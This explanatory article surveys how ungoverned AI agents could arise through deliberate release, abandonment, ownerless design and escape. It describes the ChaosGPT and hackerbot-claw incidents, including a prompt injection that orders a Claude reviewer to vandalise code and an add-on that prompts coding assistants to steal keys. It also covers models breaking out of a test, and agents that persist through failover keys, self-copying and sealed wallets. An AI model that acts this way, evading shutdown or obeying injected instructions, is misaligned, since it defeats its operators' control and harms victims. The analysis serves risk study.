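# Origins of ungoverned AI agents: deliberate release, open weights and abandonment

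## What makes an AI agent ungoverned

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools and carry out tasks with many steps. An agent normally has an operator, the person or organisation that started it and can direct or stop it. An ungoverned agent is a running agent that nobody directs, corrects or stops. Someone may have intended it to run that way, or its operator may have lost interest, lost a password or died. Legal scholars, designers and computer scientists have called such agents "orphan" and "feral", among other names, and writers on the subject disagree about where large numbers of them would come from.

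Several parties control different parts of an agent, although the word "operator" suggests a single controller. The parts that matter here are the model, the framework, persona files, credentials, money and the host.

### The parts of an agent and who holds them

The six agents in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) are a convenient example. They ran for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to mislead or break them. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus. All six used the OpenClaw framework, an open-source program that supplies the loop, memory, tools and timers. A few short text documents, called persona files, gave each agent its name, character, instructions and memories. Each agent also had credentials for its email and chat accounts. It ran around the clock on its own virtual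 machine at the cloud company Fly.io, and somebody paid for the machine and the model. The paper distinguishes the owner, who configures the agent and can revoke its permissions, from the provider, which supplies the model, and from non-owners, who can talk to the agent but have no authority over it. The paper's "owner" is the same as the "operator" here.

An agent relies on a model to make its decisions. It usually reaches the model over the internet, through an account with a model provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access. The provider can close the account or retire the model, and an agent with no model at all does nothing. But an agent can keep working after losing one model if its operator has configured others. According to *Model failover*, a page of the OpenClaw framework's documentation, when a provider revokes a key, OpenClaw sets that key aside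 for ten minutes and tries the next one. Once all of a provider's keys have failed, it moves to the next model on a list the operator drew up beforehand, and it reports failure only when the list runs out. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* says the framework can also switch to another configured model when a provider drops the default one. If the operator configured only one model, the agent has no other to switch to, and the provider's refusal stops it.

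Nobody can withdraw the OpenClaw framework, because its code is public and has already been copied. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on agents that copy themselves, counted 51,000 derived copies of OpenClaw's repository, which would still work if the original were deleted.

The operator controls an agent's persona files at first, but the agent may be able to rewrite them. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists files for operating instructions, persona and tone, the agent's name, a profile of the user, long-term memory and a daily log. Shapira and colleagues let their agents rewrite all of these, including the operating instructions. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which thirteen OpenClaw agents were denied permission to edit the persona file, in order to prevent drift. The experiment varied only the persona file in one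 comparison and only the model in another. This is possible because the files are separate from the model, so one set of files can run on many models. If a required file is missing, OpenClaw inserts a missing-file note and continues. Removing the persona files therefore leaves an agent running in the same place, though a different and blanker one.

Credentials are the keys and passwords that open the agent's accounts. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, forensically examined an OpenClaw installation and found the model keys, chat logins, persona files and task schedule in separate places on the disk. Whoever issued a credential can cancel it. If an agent loses its email login, it can no longer send email but keeps its other tools. It stops working if it loses every model key. The operator's own passwords are separate from these credentials,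 so an operator who forgets the password to a server loses control of the agent on it, but the keys stored there keep working.

An agent's money comes from the operator's card, a prepaid balance or, in some designs, a wallet that the agent itself can spend from. An agent that runs out of money stops running but can restart. For example, when credit runs out, OpenClaw disables the credential for ten minutes and then makes it eligible for use again, so a later payment from anyone can restart the agent.

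The host, whoever owns or rents out the machine, has the most direct power over an agent. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, observe that ending the process or revoking the credentials halts an ordinary agent, and that even an agent that pays for itself stops when its host shuts down if it cannot move to another machine. They use "self-sovereign" for an agent that can both pay for itself and move, so that no single party can stop it. Ending the process does not erase every copy of an agent's files, though. OpenClaw advises operators to keep a private backup of the workspace and explains how to set it up on a new machine.

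An ordinary agent can thus lose its operator and still have a host and a provider able to shut it down, but they have no reason to investigate it. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that an agent that breaks no obvious law and uses few resources resembles any other web application that calls a language model. Normally only the operator knows what the agent is for, so only the operator is in a position to notice that it has gone wrong.

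### Unattended agents and ownerless agents

An unattended agent has an operator who could stop it but is not watching. An agent is ownerless if no operator controls it any longer or ever did. An alarming bill or a complaint may bring the operator of an unattended agent back to it, but an ownerless agent has no operator to receive such a warning.

Legal writing has concentrated on ownerless agents, because lawyers need somebody to hold liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure, distinguishes agents set up to act for themselves from agents that have lost their principal, the person they acted for. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) uses "orphan" for an AI whose guardian has disappeared, and argues that rules of ownership and guardianship both fail when no human sponsor can be found. Unattended agents pose a more ordinary legal problem, since a responsible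 person exists but isn't watching them, though they may do just as much harm while unwatched.

Shapira and colleagues produced mild cases of agents running without their operators' attention. At a researcher's request, two agents began relaying messages to each other and continued for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments in which providers bill for text. Another agent, asked to keep an eye on a file, started two background scripts with no end condition and announced that the set-up was complete. The operators had full control of the machines throughout. The cost was also too small to notice. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* estimates that a single scheduled wake-up can use about 100,000 tokens if the framework sends the whole conversation history. However, these agents rarely took the initiative. They kept asking their operators for instructions, even after an operator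 had told one of them to act autonomously, and the timers often failed to fire. Some unattended agents will probably sit idle.

An agent can go from governed to ungoverned without any change to its code. Suppose Ruth, who collects old maps, rents a server, pays three years in advance and sets up an agent on it. A timer wakes the agent every half hour, which is OpenClaw's default interval. The agent searches auction listings, bids on maps below a price that Ruth has set, and writes to the sellers. The model provider charges her bank card. For the first few months Ruth governs the agent by reading its messages every evening and correcting it when it bids on reproductions.

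In the second year, Ruth takes up gardening and mutes the channel. The agent is now unattended and keeps bidding, though she still has the password and could stop it in a minute. When a seller writes to complain, the agent replies politely, and Ruth never hears about the complaint.

Then Ruth dies. Her daughter finds the maps but doesn't know about the server, and nobody else has the password. The agent now has no owner, but the timer fires at the next half hour as usual. The card works until the bank closes the account, and then the framework switches to a spare key Ruth had entered for a second provider, where she had some credit left. When that credit is gone, the agent can no longer act, though the framework stays on the server until the lease runs out. If Ruth had also installed a small open-weight model on the machine, one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, the agent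 could have continued to the end of the three years, writing to sellers even if it could no longer pay them.

Ruth's agent ran the same software the day after her death as the day before. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, makes the same point about agents that live on a blockchain and pay from their own wallets, where nothing in the system records the owner's death. Its setting is harsher than Ruth's because it has no bank or landlord, whose routine procedures eventually ended her agent. The loss of an operator is not always permanent, since the agent would have one again if the daughter found the password.

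OpenClaw calls its timer a heartbeat, which could mislead, because the timer prompts the agent to look for outstanding work and does not test whether the operator is alive. By default, OpenClaw does not send the result to any outside channel, so an operator who has not asked for messages hears nothing, whether the agent is working properly or misbehaving.

### Copying persona files and copying weights

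"An agent copied itself" can describe two very different events. Usually, the agent's persona files go to another machine, where a fresh installation of the framework runs them. *Personality Self-Replicators* estimates that the files that make one agent distinct total about 50 KB. This fits the default settings of OpenClaw, which load at most 60,000 characters of general persona text into a session. With notes and history included, the essay allows a megabyte.

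The other event is copying the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. At two bytes per number, a model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a newer open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that its files total only 1.56 terabytes. These files are about thirty million times the size of the persona files. Over a slow home connection of ten megabits per second, the persona files would take a fraction of a second to send and the weights about two weeks. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* cites Moonshot's advice to run the model on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used in AI data centres. Smaller open-weight models can run on a single computer but are less capable.

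Persona files are small because they don't include the model. A copied persona still needs access to a model, which takes credentials and money. Copied weights are the model itself, so running them takes only hardware and no provider's permission. The essay predicts that persona copying will arrive sooner but that weight copying will be far more dangerous, because a model able to steal and run its own weights would be capable enough for a takeover to be a real risk. The prediction about timing rests on file sizes and is hard to dispute, but the one about danger is a guess about which abilities a model would have at the same time.

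### The possible origins

| Origin | What happens | Resulting agent | What someone or something must copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | A person starts an agent and gives up the means to stop it | Ownerless | Persona files at most |
| Ownerless design | Developers build an agent to hold its own keys and money from the start | Ownerless | Persona files, if it moves |
| Neglect | An operator stops watching an agent that still runs | Unattended | Nothing |
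| Abandonment | The operator dies, leaves, loses access or forgets the agent | Ownerless, or unattended if merely forgotten | Nothing |
| Runaway spawning | An agent starts other agents that outlast it or that it loses track of | Either | Persona files or a set of instructions |
| Escape from a laboratory | A model gets its own weights out of its developer's control | Ownerless | Weights |

The rows overlap. Ruth's agent went from neglect to abandonment, and a person might deliberately release an agent that someone else designed to be ownerless. Laboratory escape differs from the other five routes because it begins inside a company that trains models and requires the model to get past that company's security. The other routes start with customers and hobbyists using tools anyone can obtain.

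The table omits open weights because publishing a model does not start an agent. But the model's provider can no longer stop an agent that runs on published weights, and this can help an agent of any origin. A person who wants to release an agent that cannot be recalled can choose a model that no company can withdraw. A forgotten agent on a home computer can run without a monthly bill to remind anyone that it exists. An agent that cannot copy its own weights out of a laboratory might still send out its persona files to run on a publicly available model. However, the largest open models need so much hardware that anyone running one depends on a data centre, whose owner expects payment.

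People who rank these origins differently mostly disagree on four questions. One is how many people would deliberately release an agent or design one to have no owner. A handful of enthusiasts would matter much less than thousands, unless their agents multiply. Another is how long an agent lasts without an operator. If a failed payment or a changed password stops most of them within weeks, few abandoned agents will survive, however many operators disappear.

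If agents often start other agents that keep running, the number of ungoverned agents no longer depends on the number of careless or reckless people. One possible technical tie to an owner is a lease that lapses unless the operator renews it. Such a lease would have stopped Ruth's agent soon after her death. It would be less effective against a person who wants the agent to have no owner and can edit the code, unless the host or the provider enforces it from outside.

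## The case that someone will release agents on purpose

The case that someone will release an agent on purpose rests on how many people could do it. OpenClaw is free to download, servers are cheap to rent, and an agent's persona files are tiny. If thousands of people could each start an agent and then throw away the means of stopping it, most never would, but their restraint would not stop the others. Whether an agent is released would therefore depend on the most reckless person among them.

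Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that when many people have access to a technology that can do great harm, one person is enough to cause it, and recklessness can be as dangerous as malice. For example, if one research team is excited to publish an AI system with biological skills, the system comes out even if every other team thinks the risk is too great. They apply the same argument to agents, which they expect some people to release out of spite, out of ideology or because they think AIs deserve freedom.

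### The unilateralist's curse and the arithmetic of release

Philosophers had already worked out a narrower version of the problem, in which everybody wants only the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several such people who can each take a step that affects all the others. If each follows their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much, since every other bidder valued the item at less. Similarly, a person who acts when everyone else holds back has probably underestimated the harm.

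Suppose that publishing a certain system would do more harm than good, and that twenty laboratories could each publish it. Each laboratory studies the question honestly and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If they judge independently, the chance that all twenty decide correctly is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one publishes the system is about 88%.

The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, uses the term "unilateralist's curse" more loosely. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #2* calls ChaosGPT, an agent that a user told to destroy humanity, an example of the curse because one person is enough to ask a capable AI to do harm. But the curse concerns people who misjudge the common good, and someone who asks for harm isn't pursuing it. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone. It might persuade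 a well-meaning engineer, but it wouldn't stop somebody who wants chaos.

Critics of the unilateralist's curse have also mostly had well-meaning people in mind. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse does not apply to everyone, since people who allow for their own fallibility will act less often. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle. Both may be right about scientists and dissidents, but neither gives a reason to think that a hostile or careless person will hold back.

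The arithmetic is the same whether people act from error or from malice. Let p be the chance that one person releases an agent, and n the number of people able to. One person holds back with probability 1 − p, and all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one person acts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 10,000 able people (n), each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of acting (p), the chance that at least one acts is about 63%. With 100,000 people it is above 99.99%, and with 1,000 it is below 10%. Changing p tenfold has almost exactly the same effect as changing n tenfold. Nobody has measured p, so the formula cannot produce a forecast, but it does show why a release can be likely even if hardly anyone would carry one out. The chance also depends on the period. If it is 63% in one year and nothing changes, it is close to certainty over ten years.

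The formula assumes that people decide independently, but they read the same news and copy each other. This correlation makes a release less likely and a cluster of releases more likely. Suppose the idea is equally likely to never catch on, making p zero, or to become a fashion, doubling p to 2 in 10,000. The average p is unchanged, but the chance of at least one release falls from 63% to 43%. If the idea does catch on, two people on average will act instead of one.

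It also assumes equal access, but the people who most want to release an agent may lack the skill, the money or a capable model. Several of the remedies that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, such as checking customers' identities before giving them access, work by reducing n.

The formula leaves out whether the released agent survives. If only one released agent in a hundred lasts long enough to matter, p effectively falls a hundredfold, and the 63% becomes about 1%. Anyone who expects deliberate release to matter must therefore assume either a great many reckless people or an agent that lasts.

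### ChaosGPT

The first well-known attempt came in April 2023, about a month after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. Auto-GPT, a new open-source framework, had the model break a user's goal into steps and carry them out. It could search the web, read and write files, run code and start other GPT agents. It normally asked for the user's approval before each action. Its "continuous mode" removed this check, and its developers warned that the program might run forever or do things the user would not usually authorise.

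An anonymous user turned on continuous mode, named the agent ChaosGPT and filmed the result. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the user described it as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and gave it five goals: destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos and destruction, manipulate people, and attain immortality.

ChaosGPT began by searching Google for the most destructive weapons. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* recounts that the agent learned about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961, from a news article and decided to tweet about it to attract followers interested in weapons. It then started a helper agent running on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to research weapons. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT wrote a plan to deceive the helper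 and told it to ignore its programming, but this didn't work, so it went back to Google. When Vice reported the episode, the practical results were two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

Reports differ on which model made ChaosGPT's decisions. The Decoder says it was GPT-3.5, accessed through OpenAI's official API. Futurism describes Auto-GPT as an attempt to make GPT-4 autonomous and mentions GPT-3.5 only as the helper, and Hendrycks and colleagues also link the agent to GPT-4. Auto-GPT could use either model, so the question remains open. The answer makes little difference to how long the agent could last, because both models ran only on machines that OpenAI controlled.

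The agent could not keep running once its user lost interest. It needed an OpenAI account, which OpenAI could close, and a Twitter profile to reach anyone, which Twitter could suspend. It also needed a computer to run on, and a contributor to *ChaosGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, doubted that it was still running. The contributor wrote that anyone could run the same program on a laptop, and that "the whole thing stops" when the laptop is off. Vice's account stops at the end of the video and does not report a shutdown.

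ChaosGPT's operator was filming it, so it was never ownerless or even unattended. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "merely a warning" because it could not plan far ahead, hack computers, or survive and spread. By 2026, agents could at least hack computers.

### hackerbot-claw

GitHub is a website where programmers keep and share code. Anyone can propose a change to a public project there, and many projects run automatic checks on each proposal. Some of those checks have access to credentials that allow changes to the project. In late February 2026 an account called hackerbot-claw began looking for projects whose checks would run a stranger's code.

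The account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, though nobody outside has confirmed which model it used. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* identifies the framework as OpenClaw, which fits the account's name and the lobster emoji it left on its work. SC Media reports the account's claim that it scanned about 47,000 repositories, the stores of code that projects keep on GitHub. It attacked far fewer. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by engineers at Datadog, one of the companies it targeted, counts 16 proposed changes, two bug reports and eight comments across nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March.

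It is unclear how often the attacker succeeded. The first detailed report, Sharma's *hackerbot-claw* (2026), gives at least four successes out of seven targets in one place, five in another and at least six in a third. InfoQ (2026) reports five. The counts differ partly because some attempts ran code but achieved nothing. Hamsen and colleagues confirm that the attacker ran code in one of Datadog's automatic checks, but it managed only to add a harmless change on a side branch, because the company had restricted what those checks could do.

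The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used program that scans software for security flaws. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, reconstructs how the attacker stole a credential with control over the whole project and, in under 45 minutes, defaced its front page, made the repository private and deleted 97 published releases. The attacker also published a malicious add-on for code editors under the name of Trivy's maker, Aqua Security. The add-on prompted any AI coding assistants on a developer's machine to collect passwords and keys. Cohen found no public trace of a victim, though he notes that data could have left by other routes.

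One target project used an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude, to review proposed changes. The attacker replaced Claude's instruction file with orders to vandalise the project and approve the result. Claude recognised the trick within 82 seconds and refused. Twelve minutes later the attacker tried again with more official wording, and Claude refused again. If the attacker's description of itself was true, it also ran on an Anthropic model. Training may make a model refuse orders it recognises as hostile, but that offers little protection when an operator can present an attack as security research.

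The early reports suggested that nobody was in charge of the campaign. Sharma wrote that this "wasn't a human attacker working weekends". Robinson (2026) called the campaign autonomous in a security advisory, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, and Genkin (2026) called the account an autonomous bot in *hackerbot-claw Operation Review*. Some of the work was certainly too fast for a person to type, with only 11 seconds between copying one project and uploading the first change to it.

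Cohen concluded from the schedule and speed of the activity that a human operator was using a language model to carry out the work, and calls the autonomous persona "partly functional, partly cover story". Somebody registered a related web address on 31 January, three weeks before the GitHub account existed. Somebody also manually started ten of the 69 recorded runs of the program that updated the account's public profile, in four sessions at two regular times of day. Half an hour after the Trivy theft, the profile's updates slowed from every 30 minutes to every five hours, as if somebody had decided to attract less attention.

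BoostSecurity also reported that a throwaway account had attacked Trivy about five hours before hackerbot-claw's campaign began, and had practised a similar attack on a test project a month earlier. One of Trivy's maintainers studied the logs and thought both accounts probably belonged to the same attacker. This preparation also makes a human operator much more likely than an agent acting for itself, although nobody has publicly identified the person.

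The campaign ended within about ten days of the account's creation. GitHub removed the account, and the attacker's web address stopped working on 1 March. Sharma and Datadog's engineers both record activity on 2 March, so if all the dates are right, the last attempts pointed to an address that no longer worked. The account's profile listed two cryptocurrency wallets under the heading "Keep Me Running". Neither received a payment, so whoever operated the agent must have covered its costs some other way.

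People can easily mistake an agent whose operator is unknown for one that has no operator. Nobody could say who ran hackerbot-claw, so its victims had no one to complain to, but somebody was steering it and could have stopped it at any point.

### Agents and worms on other people's machines

A quieter incident in the same months came closer to producing ungoverned agents. An attacker compromised Cline, a tool for programming with AI, so that it also installed OpenClaw with full access to the user's machine. *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) reports that the attack reached about 4,000 machines before anyone noticed. The attacker's identity is unknown, and OpenClaw apparently arrived without instructions. Lemmer-Webber had no doubt that it was still running on many of the machines without their owners' knowledge.

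Those installations probably don't count as agents, because a copy of OpenClaw with no model account and no task is an idle program. If the attacker had supplied both, thousands of people would have unknowingly hosted agents. These would have belonged to the attacker until the attacker could no longer reach them, and then they would have had no owner. Lemmer-Webber predicted in March 2026 that an agent-driven worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, was months away at most. She expected it to carry instructions and use the credentials on each machine to reach the next.

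Criminals have already given away the code of an ordinary worm, one that no language model directs. TeamPCP, a criminal group, used a worm called Shai-Hulud to steal programmers' credentials and plant malicious code in their projects. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the source code of the worm's third version appeared online in May 2026. In August the Australian police arrested two men they accuse of belonging to the group. But by then, according to Pluto Security's *The Fall of TeamPCP* (2026), other attackers had built their own tools on the published code, and the arrests did not affect them. Publishing a hostile agent's code would likewise raise n for every later release, whatever happened to the first person. TeamPCP may also be linked to hackerbot-claw through the Trivy project. The group's leader said in May that a "good partner" had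 shown them their original way into Trivy, but nobody has established that this partner was hackerbot-claw's operator.

The most alarming agents of 2026 were not released deliberately. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot’s rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* reports on a fleet of agents that probed protected systems while trying to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. Tencent, whose cloud service they ran on, traced them to evaluations of other companies' models. In both cases, somebody had started the agents for an ordinary purpose, and the agents went beyond it. MJ Rathbun, an agent that published an attack on a software developer in February, belongs with the hobby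 agents that nobody supervised.

### Launching an agent and letting it go

ChaosGPT was a stunt. Its user gave it a cartoon villain's personality and published a recording of it, and it never tried to break into anyone's computer. hackerbot-claw was an attack, because it broke into other people's projects and stole from them, but it was also very much a stunt. It kept a public scoreboard, told Trivy's maintainers in internet slang that they were safe now, and tried to make Datadog's AI assistant write a fun short story about hackerbot-claw. The Cline compromise was an attack with no visible purpose.

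People who launch an agent for a stunt or an attack have reasons to keep control of it, such as getting footage or collecting what it steals. The public record shows that people launch hostile agents within weeks of getting a new tool, but none of these cases clearly shows someone launching an agent and then giving up the means to stop it. The p in the formula has to cover both launching the agent and giving up control. If only one hostile launch in a hundred ends with the operator giving up control, that reduces p by a factor of a hundred, on top of the discount for agents that don't survive.

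Defenders of the view reasonably reply that an operator can lose control of an agent without choosing to. A criminal may flee, lose a password or go to prison. hackerbot-claw's operator fell silent within days, and the campaign stopped because the account and the server disappeared too. If the agent had been running on a prepaid machine with an open-weight model, it might have kept working without its operator. That case would count partly as abandonment, because the operator would have launched the agent deliberately but not meant to lose control of it.

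People who believe that AIs deserve freedom, or that they should replace humanity, would also have a reason to release an agent and none to keep control of it. Such people may be rare, but the formula shows that their rarity offers little protection when enough people have the means to release one. They would, however, need an agent that could keep running without them, and neither ChaosGPT nor hackerbot-claw could pay for its own model or server. Automaton, a published agent design, is meant to let an agent earn the money to pay for both.

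## The case that agents will be built to have no owner

Automaton's maker wanted an agent that could run without an owner, and some researchers expect ungoverned agents to come from designs like it. Someone who releases an ordinary agent has to give up the means of stopping it, but a designer can leave those means out by giving the agent its own keys and money and a way to move between machines. People might do this for profit, on principle, or to put an agent beyond the reach of courts and platforms.

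Developers may have a financial reason to give up ownership of an agent. In the usual arrangement, as Hu and Fangting describe it, a person sets an agent to trade or sell services, keeps the keys and collects the surplus. But Qu and colleagues argue that many of the risks to that income come from platforms, which can suspend the agent's accounts, limit its access or change their rules. An agent that depends on no single platform should earn more reliably. Giving up the keys can also attract investors. Most existing agents with wallets raise money by issuing a cryptocurrency token, and buyers worry that the developer will empty the wallet and vanish, which traders call a rug pull. In *truth of AI Agent*, Phala, a company that rents out secure computing, praises one agent as "unruggable" because secure hardware protects it.

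Other builders object to agents having owners at all. Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami wanted an artificial agent that "lives for itself, not as a tool for humans", and ran a first version on a test network in 2022 (*Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain*, 2024). Qu and colleagues expect some developers to release agents as open-ended experiments, in the spirit of Bitcoin and the early World Wide Web.

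### What a self-sovereign agent would need

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties. Operational independence means it works without real-time human supervision. Resource autonomy means it obtains enough money or computing credit to run without a fixed human sponsor. Persistence means it can move, copy or restart itself on other machines, which makes it hard for any one party to shut it down. Adaptive capability means it can change its strategies and tools when conditions change.

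An agent could acquire these properties one at a time, and Qu and colleagues set out four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and money from a sponsor | Anyone who ends the process or revokes the credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money and earn enough to cover its costs | Its host, or a company that closes an account it depends on |
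| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies on new machines and pass on its keys and memory | Hosts that remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise and test its own strategies and code | No single party |

ChaosGPT and hackerbot-claw were both at the first level. To reach the second, an agent must expect to earn at least as much as it spends:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

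E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The costs on the right are model calls, outside tools, servers, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures and retries.

Qu and colleagues cite figures suggesting that an agent could almost meet this condition. One developer claimed that his agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The Chinese company MiniMax says that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour, or $168 for a nonstop week. An agent that matched both claims would have $32 a week left for its server, tools, fees and mistakes. But both figures come from people promoting their own work, and the blog income may not continue. An agent that breaks even on average can also run out of money in a bad month unless it has savings.

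The third level has a condition of its own, which is that copies start faster than hosts take them down:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Suppose each running copy starts another every ten days on average, and hosts remove each copy after twenty days on average. The number of copies then grows by about 5% a day and doubles in two weeks. If hosts remove copies after five days on average, the number halves every week. Even when removal takes twenty days, a population that starts with one copy has a 50% chance of dying out, because hosts may remove the first few copies before they multiply. If it starts with ten copies, the chance is about one in a thousand.

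This arithmetic holds only if hosts remove copies independently. If every copy uses the same model provider, one decision by that provider can stop them all. Copies also cost money to run, so an agent that cannot pay for them must steal computing power or find it free.

A developer's hold over the copies depends on who controls their money. If each copy has an independent wallet and keeps what it earns, the developer has neither control nor income. If all the copies use a shared wallet that the developer set up, the developer can take the profits, and can withdraw the funds to stop the copies from working or multiplying. In the third arrangement, which Qu and colleagues call taxation, each copy has a private wallet and pays part of its surplus into a second wallet that it shares with the developer.

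They expect the shared and taxed designs to come first, because those pay the developer. This is a problem for the view that profit will produce ownerless agents. Agents that run on a shared wallet still have an owner, who can cut off their money. Taxed agents could be both ownerless and profitable, but investigators could trace the payments to the developer.

Qu and colleagues concede that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. A large part of the reason is that agents struggle to earn enough to support themselves. In 2025, leading agents succeeded about 2.5% of the time on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects such as 3D modelling and architectural design, though models have improved a great deal since. Qu and colleagues also describe obstacles that are harder to quantify: small errors build up over long jobs, an agent that rewrites its own instructions can break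 what used to work, and benchmarks rarely measure whether an agent earned more than it spent. They reply that an agent needs to be profitable only in one narrow trade, or only some of the time, and that falling costs will make more trades viable.

### An attempt to make agents earn their keep

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on OpenClaw for about twelve weeks and gave them no task except to continue existing. Two used Anthropic's Claude, two used Google's Gemini, one used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and one used a small model on a local machine. Every model call reduced an agent's budget, and an agent that ran out of money counted as dead. During the run, the researchers deleted OpenClaw's default instruction against pursuing self-preservation, replication or resources, and told the agents they were artificial life.

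The agents began with a fixed balance of $600, which ran out before any of them had earned enough to keep going. From 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day instead. The only income that *OpenLife* reports came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5, a third of a day's allowance, for a short book of essays by an agent called sami.

Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. The agents were poor at finding useful work for themselves, although the same models do well when given a problem. Websites also kept them out with phone verification and CAPTCHAs, and payment sites blocked them. People had to create accounts for the agents and repair them when they broke. Better models will probably be better at finding work, but they will still have no phone number or legal identity.

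The experiment was small, and the researchers kept changing the software while it ran, so it cannot show that agents are unable to support themselves. But these agents were trying to cover their costs, and their income fell far short. They also worked on cheaper ways to survive. They designed an "Escape Pod" protocol but did not complete it. Under the protocol, the group would agree that an agent's host had died before an encrypted copy of the agent moved elsewhere.

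Qu and colleagues worry that an agent under pressure to earn will discover that crime pays better than honest work. Masumori and colleagues saw no sign of this in their agents, or of attempts to escape containment, but people were watching the agents and could halt any of them.

### Keys that the deployer cannot read

Even an agent with money and mobility has an owner if its developer still has the passwords. The developer can promise to forget them, but nobody can check. A trusted execution environment, which is a sealed part of a computer's processor, makes such a promise checkable. Hu and Rong explain in *Sovereign Agents* (2026) that neither the computer's operating system nor the cloud company's administrators can read the environment's memory.

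A program running in the sealed area generates a secret key from random numbers and never sends it out, so even the developer who wrote the program never sees it. The program publishes only the matching address, to which anyone can send money. When the agent spends money, the program signs the payment inside the sealed area and releases only the signature.

A dishonest developer could write a program that secretly leaks the key, so the hardware also issues a certificate, called a remote attestation. It contains a digital fingerprint of the running code and a signature that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. Outsiders can compute the fingerprint of the published code and compare the two. If they match, and the published code has no instruction that reveals the key, the developer does not have it. This proof depends on the chip being secure and on outsiders reading the code correctly.

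*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of protection that computer systems can offer: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Sealed hardware provides confidentiality by keeping secrets and integrity by preventing tampering. Blockchains are particularly strong on availability, which means that the system stays up, because many independent computers run them together. A sealed area on one machine stops when somebody turns off the machine. Sealed keys can therefore prevent an owner from directing an agent, but they cannot prevent the machine's owner from stopping it.

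Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the threats from combining AI with cryptocurrency, but say researchers still need to find out which of these threats are realistic. Developers have already tried several parts of such agents.

### TEE_HEE and Spore.fun

The first wave of these experiments followed Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own Twitter account and cryptocurrency wallet. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) treats it as the first agent of this kind. The researcher Andy Ayrey launched it in June 2024 as performance art. According to Hu and Rong, it persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in bitcoin, and a token that its supporters created briefly reached a valuation of $1 billion. The money came from attention and speculation, which Qu and colleagues consider a fragile source of income.

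A human also had to copy Truth Terminal's posts to Twitter by hand, so nobody could be sure that the chatbot had written them. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* presents TEE_HEE, an agent meant to remove this doubt. Members of Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, a blockchain research group, launched it on 29 October 2024. Its program ran in sealed hardware, where it changed the passwords to its email and Twitter accounts to ones its makers never saw and generated the key to its own wallet. It then posted every half hour.

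TEE_HEE was never ownerless, because its makers could stop it at any moment. They wrote that they could "simply pull the power plug" on the one machine that ran it. The outside model service it sent its questions to could also have refused to answer, and Twitter could have suspended its account. Nobody could post in the agent's name or change its code for the first seven days, after which the program was due to reveal the passwords to an administrator. It is unclear what happened to it afterwards. The launch also showed how quickly speculators can gather around such an agent. By Phala's timeline, a stranger created a token named after the technology 34 minutes after the makers announced TEE_HEE.

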